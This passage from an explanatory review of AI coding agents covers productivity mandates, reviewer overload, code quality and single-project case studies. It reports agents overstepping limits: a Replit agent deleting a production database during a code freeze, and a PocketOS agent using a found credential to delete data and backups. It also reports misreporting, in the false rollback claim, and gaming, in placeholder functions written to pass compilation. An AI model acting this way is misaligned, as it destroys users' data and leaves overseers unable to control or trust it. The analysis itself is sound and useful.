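The close fit isn't strong evidence for the model, because the researchers chose two parameters to match only five numbers. They also fitted it only to data from autocomplete, which just helps with writing code. Agents produced far more pull requests than the model would predict from their lines of code, presumably because they help with later stages too. The 0.25 therefore describes how people worked with a 2022 tool, and the limit should loosen as agents do more of the testing and review.

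### A company told to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest field case of management pressure. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

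The company reached the target in the tenth month, but the announcement itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more. By April 2026 the researchers put the gain at about 1.5 times a developer's earlier output, after adjusting for changes that affected everyone in a given month.

The size of that gain is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, gave average adoption effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods may underestimate an effect that grows with use.

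The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the same work doesn't seem to have been split into more pull requests to meet the target. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance.

Reviewers took on much of the extra work. The company's pull requests increased to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The pull requests were also longer, so the amount of code per reviewer more than doubled.

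| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Human reviewers did at least as much in total as before. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment. By the table's figures, the number of pull requests with no human review rose roughly ninefold, because the unreviewed share nearly tripled while the total number of pull requests more than tripled.

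Careful review also remained slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review.

Other companies also let some changes skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that merges low-risk automated changes and sends riskier ones to human reviewers. This makes sense if the system can recognise risk, but a harmful change like the billing team's week-four repair can look minor.

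### Overloaded or complacent reviewers

Reviewers may have approved code without comment because they had too little time or because they had come to trust it. The second explanation would be an example of automation complacency, the tendency of people supervising a usually reliable automatic system to check it less closely. Hiring more reviewers would ease a shortage of time but might do little about misplaced trust.

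*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers of agent code in public repositories approved more of it over time and examined it less. The reviewers may have become complacent, but the study did not measure code quality directly, so the increase in approvals could also have been a reasonable response to better code.

Awan (2026) tested the idea by following 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they began working with agents, and comparing them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. After adoption, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews in the comparison group changed in the same way, so Awan attributes the decline to wider changes in how people develop software.

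However, developers can use AI privately in a repository with no visible agent activity, which is the same problem that led Demirer and colleagues to take their comparison group from the previous year. If AI had made reviewers less careful in both groups, comparing the groups would not show this.

Awan also found that testing improved slightly after adoption and that pull request descriptions grew 77% longer. The better testing is evidence against a general decline in effort. The longer descriptions are weaker evidence, because agents may have written them.

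Two other results weaken the explanation that reviewers simply trust AI code too much. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for changes over several months in the wording that marks a useful review comment on agent code, and found none. At the company that doubled its output, AI-written pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review, and received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Reviewers there don't seem to have trusted AI code more than their colleagues' code, so overload is the more likely explanation.

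Even a recorded human approval doesn't prove that a person read the code. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup that began to require approval from someone other than the author of a change. One engineer there had agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided what to post. This may be a sensible use of the engineer's time. One of these reviews found a test that failed in three of five local runs even though the automated checks had passed. In a dataset, however, an approval like this looks the same as one from someone who read every line.

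### What a steady revert rate misses

At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. A revert undoes a merged change, so reverts should have become more common if reviewers had let much more bad code through. The researchers interpret the fall as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out problems that are hidden or slower to appear.

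The billing project's revert rate, for example, would be zero, because the team fixed the rounding error with a new pull request and never noticed the project's other faults. If another feature already depends on a bad change, reverting the change may also cause more trouble than repairing it.

The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. He and his colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer increased 1.4 times while total pull requests per developer increased 1.8 times. Customers would notice the number of failures more than the share of changes that failed.

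The merge rate is no better a measure of quality, because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. If the company accepts more changes without human review, a stable merge rate could mean that bad changes now get through.

The researchers therefore also looked for repairs. Bug-fix pull requests per developer increased 2.6 times, more than any other type, but the data didn't include the company's issue records, so some fixes may have addressed old faults. After merging an AI-written change, developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week. They were also about 5 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which suggests that they were busier. This check misses faults that someone else repaired or that took more than two weeks to surface.

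### Agent code after the merge

Public repositories let researchers follow agent code for longer. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracked merged changes by five agents for 90 days and compared them with changes people made during the same period in repositories that also received agent code. The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to tell apart.

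Agents and people did different tasks, so a low rate could mean that an agent got easier ones. The study detected reverts from the messages on later commits to the file each change had altered most. This method would miss cases where a developer rewrote the code without saying so, and might count a revert of some other change to the same file. The data ends in July 2025, and all these agents have changed a lot since.

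Kraishan also scanned the added code for patterns that often indicate security problems and found them in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, though its typical pull request was about eight times as long as other agents'. That may partly explain why the developer sessions collected by Baumann and colleagues, most of which used Claude Code, had more security warnings when the agent wrote nearly all the code.

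*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) tracked individual lines of code. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines that agents wrote and 2.7% of the lines that people wrote. The gap appeared almost immediately after merging, which suggests that many of the faults in agent code got through review. People made more than half of the fixes to agent code.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes a study of whole files that seems to contradict this result. In that study, developers most often changed AI-generated files to extend their features, and human-written files to fix bugs. People did about 83% of the maintenance on the AI-generated files. In another study the paper describes, human commits kept all their added lines more often than commits by any of five agents did, but the differences were small.

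The choice of unit probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Suppose an agent adds 500 lines in one commit, a person adds 50 in another, and each line has a 1% chance of needing repair later. The agent's commit will almost certainly need a repair, while the person's has about a 60% chance of needing none. The code is equally reliable line for line, but counting intact commits makes the agent look much worse. Counting unchanged files has a different problem, because new files are often changed to add features, whoever wrote them.

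These studies also miss any fault that nobody finds and fixes within the study period, so a neglected project can appear to have fewer faults than a well-maintained one.

### Complexity across a whole project

Merged code can work and still make a project harder to change. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) summarises a study of open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor. Development sped up considerably at first, but the gain faded. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 41%. Both increases lasted, and the study found that the lower quality slowed later development.

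Structural complexity predicted very little in the experiments where agents extended earlier code. Unlike the Cursor projects, though, those experiments were short and had no human maintainers. However, developers may have slowed down partly because the novelty of Cursor wore off.

Another study that *A Few Pages of Markdown* cites found that AI-assisted code needed more rework to meet a project's standards, and that the project's core developers did a disproportionate share of it. These developers are also the people most likely to know an unwritten rule such as the accountant's.

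The effect of agents also depends on which AI tools a project used before. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found large gains in speed where agents were a project's first AI tool, and very small gains where developers already had AI in their code editors. Simpler tools may therefore provide part of the benefit that a team credits to agents.

Written instructions may reduce the decline in quality. *A Few Pages of Markdown* reports that quality fell less after agent adoption in projects that had saved AI configuration, such as a CLAUDE.md file, in the repository. Teams that write these files may also be more careful in other ways, so the files may explain only part of the difference.

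### Working hours and release dates

He and colleagues also checked whether developers met the target by working longer. The average developer was active on 15.2 days a month in April 2026, up from 14.1 before the mandate. The share of activity outside their usual hours rose from 7% to 11%, and active weekend days rose from 0.3 to 0.6 a month. Extra days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

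These figures are based on when people saved code, opened pull requests and wrote reviews. They probably overstate the extra work, because more pull requests leave more timestamps even if nobody works longer. They also can't show how developers felt when working late, or whether they were hurrying or just checking on an agent that had finished.

A yearly output target is also a different kind of pressure from a release date. A developer who falls behind in March can catch up in April, but the billing team had to have credit notes ready by a particular Friday. The data didn't include the company's release records, so the researchers couldn't compare the days before a release with other days. Demirer and colleagues had release dates, but used them to measure output and didn't examine how work changed as a release approached.

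## Accounts of single projects

An account of a single project can show how a failure developed step by step, which company records seldom do. Most of these accounts come from people with a product to promote or someone to blame, and people rarely write about projects where nothing remarkable happened.

### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. By the ninth day he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent still deleted the production database, which held the live data.

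The agent also had an instruction to show every proposed change before making it (SFist, 2025). But it could reach the live database from the development environment, so the freeze and the instruction worked only if the agent obeyed them.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, but in a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. The agent was wrong in both accounts, and Lemkin might have lost the data permanently if he had believed it.

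When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. A language model can write a plausible explanation without access to the real cause, so the agent's answer isn't evidence that it was under pressure.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and offered a refund. The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing the code. *The system around the code* (Siddiqi, 2026) argues that people wrongly treated this as an AI problem when the solution was basic good engineering practice. That argument is reasonable for the deletion, but separate databases wouldn't have stopped the agent from giving false information about the rollback.

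### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A similar failure happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a startup using Cursor with Claude Opus. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that three months of customer data disappeared in nine seconds. The startup's founder, Jer Crane, published an account on 25 April.

Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, reports that the agent found a credential (a key or password that grants access) in the code while working on a routine task. It used the credential to reach the production database, then deleted the database and, after that, the backups. Smith wrote this months later, so these details are less certain than the loss, which Crane confirmed.

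Crane held Cursor and Claude Opus responsible, but many readers blamed him. Both could be right, since an agent shouldn't use a credential that nobody gave it for the task, and a company shouldn't leave one where an agent can find it during a routine task.

Experienced users of Claude Code tend to let the agent run and interrupt it when they see trouble. That wouldn't have helped here, because the deletion took nine seconds and hardly anyone could have noticed and stopped it in that time.

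### Months without much supervision

For three or four months, HumanLayer's team let agents develop software with light supervision and deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents could recover. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the result was 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code in which four processes exchanged messages through several channels. The team eventually archived all of the code.

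Dex Horthy, the founder of HumanLayer, thinks bad code spreads because agents read a project and imitate its patterns. The billing team's duplicated tax calculation could spread this way if a later agent assumed that copying code was normal in the project. But HumanLayer had no comparison project, so its experience doesn't show whether bad code spread through imitation or for other reasons, such as having no one in charge of the design.

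The company sells a platform on which people direct agents and keep control of the design, so it benefits from this story. The experiment was also harsher than ordinary work, since most teams would repair bad code when they saw it. The experiment shows that agents can fail to clean up a project when they work unsupervised, but it is weak evidence about closely supervised agents.

Horthy has also tested newer models on six problems from SlopCodeBench. Fable and Sol each passed every test at 10 of the 30 checkpoints. That rate is higher than any in the original paper, but it comes from a much smaller set of problems. Every model accumulated defects as the problems went on.

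OpenAI reports a more successful project in *Harness Engineering*. Three engineers used Codex to build a product from an empty repository, and Codex wrote even the first version of the instructions for agents. After five months, the team had merged about 1,500 pull requests and the repository had about a million lines, roughly thirty times as many as HumanLayer abandoned.

OpenAI sells Codex, so it has a commercial interest in these figures. They measure output and don't show how hard the code is to change. Still, the team kept merging changes for five months, which suggests that a project written by agents can go that long without collapsing.

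### Bun in eleven days

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download its command-line tool over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to prevent recurring crashes and memory leaks, many of which happened because the code used memory after releasing it or never released it. Bun was originally written in Zig, which leaves it to the programmer to avoid these mistakes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of them.

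In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code into Rust by hand. He had no release date to meet and planned to spend a week testing whether a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 could do it. He works for Anthropic, which makes the model and bought Bun in 2025.

The work went in this order:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, and Claude saved the rules in a guide.
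2. Agents tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files.
3. Agents translated the rest. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections.
4. Agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, and then through the failing tests.
5. Sumner merged the new version after every test had passed on all six platforms. He first checked that the tests were really running.

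The work took 11 days, with about 64 agents running at its peak, and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner spent most of that time watching the agents' output and correcting their instructions. He compared much of the new code with the old himself, but relied on the tests and the AI reviewers for the rest.

The agents made serious mistakes. Two minutes into the main translation, some ran commands that set aside or discard unsaved changes, which interfered with the other agents' work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that would compile, agents replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders. He changed the instructions and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it. He says the problem stopped within a few hours.

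By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a condition also added a file to a list. Zig always ran the line, but Rust leaves such checks out of release builds, so the file was never added. As a result, a feature that updates a web page while a developer edits it failed in some projects, although it worked in debug builds.

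Another regression occurred because an agent had put in a temporary value that nobody replaced. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit.

The new version was already in heavy use before its official release. Claude Code had run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found the unreleased version's number in his copy. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, also used it in production.

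Sumner says the new version fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version, some of them through later work. Known bugs therefore seem to have decreased, though the counts come from Bun's own team. Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 list 202 further fixes, but this number can't be used as a count of translation mistakes, because old bugs and new features also need fixes.

### GitHub's piece-by-piece rewrite

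GitHub rewrote the harness behind its Copilot agent from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Toub (2026), the engineer who led the work, says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. The AI bill was about $120,000.

Sumner had replaced everything at once because he thought a gradual change would need too much temporary code. GitHub instead connected the old and new code so they could run together, and kept publishing releases while it merged the port in 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

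GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, but Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that colleagues also reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. He adds that no human read all of the new code.

That is plausible given the amount of code. If the 128 pull requests contained all 800,000 lines, they averaged 6,250 lines each. At 200 lines an hour, careful reading would take about 31 hours per pull request and 4,000 hours in total, which is full-time work for seven people over the whole project. The project therefore had to rely on automated tests for much of the checking.

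In GitHub's benchmarks, the new version ran at least three times as fast as the old one. The company also says it maintained the quality of the code, but speed tests don't measure that.

### Why a working original helps

Engineers have long warned against rewrites. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) recalls a 2000 essay in which Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. Developers could spend a year on a rewrite that gave customers nothing new. With agents, rewrites take much less work, and they are also a task that suits agents well.

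The main reason is that the old program shows what the new one should do. A team can give both programs the same input, and any difference in the output is either a bug or a deliberate change. Bun's developers had written their tests in TypeScript, so the same tests, with over a million individual checks, worked on both versions.

If the billing team had asked an agent to translate its existing tool into another language, the team could have run both versions on last month's invoices and compared the exports. Any missing invoices would have shown up, even though no test covered the export. But credit notes had no old version to compare with, and the only source for the rounding rule was the accountant.

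A rewrite also has less of the dependence that, for Peng and colleagues, makes a project long. Once Sumner had set the translation rules, agents could translate hundreds of files at once, and the old code already contained most of the design decisions. When a product's requirements change, each new feature can show that an earlier decision was wrong, as in SlopCodeBench.

Bun's original Zig code was an imperfect guide, however, and the agents copied at least one old mistake from it. A very large set of tests also missed 19 regressions, so a team with fewer tests should expect to miss more.

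A team's ability to undo mistakes matters as much as whether the agent makes them. Bun's agents also ran destructive commands, but they were working on a separate copy of the code, and customers still had the Zig version. When the tests threatened to use up the machine's memory and processing power, Sumner had the operating system limit them rather than relying on instructions alone. At Replit and PocketOS, the agents could reach live data, so a single bad command directly affected customers' or users' records.

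Supervision helps only if the supervisor steps in. Sumner had written the first version of Bun, so he could recognise a bad translation and knew which rules to change. HumanLayer's team presumably knew enough to recognise bad code too, but its experiment required the team to leave that code alone.

The Bun and GitHub projects had a working original to copy, automated tests and experienced engineers in charge, so their success can't show which of these mattered most. OpenAI's project had no original, which suggests that having one isn't essential.

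### How often, and whether a deadline was to blame

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. A team can't estimate from this count how likely such damage is, because nobody knows how many similar jobs ended without trouble. Cyera also sells data security, so it has a reason to look for alarming cases. Tang and colleagues found very few breakdowns in ordinary sessions that were hard to reverse, which suggests that losses like the one at PocketOS are unusual.

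The reported successes are a selected group too. Companies have good reason to announce a rewrite finished in record time, but they may never mention one they abandon. HumanLayer is an exception because it had reason to report its failure, which supports its sales pitch.

None of these accounts shows that a deadline caused a failure. The code freeze in Replit's case doesn't show that anyone was hurrying the agent, although teams often freeze their code shortly before a release. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine task. Even if a prompt is urgent, a single run, like the one behind the billing team's false report, can't show that the urgency caused the failure.

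A team can still act on the sequence of events by taking credentials out of its code and keeping backups where an agent can't delete them, even if it doesn't know how often agents look for either.
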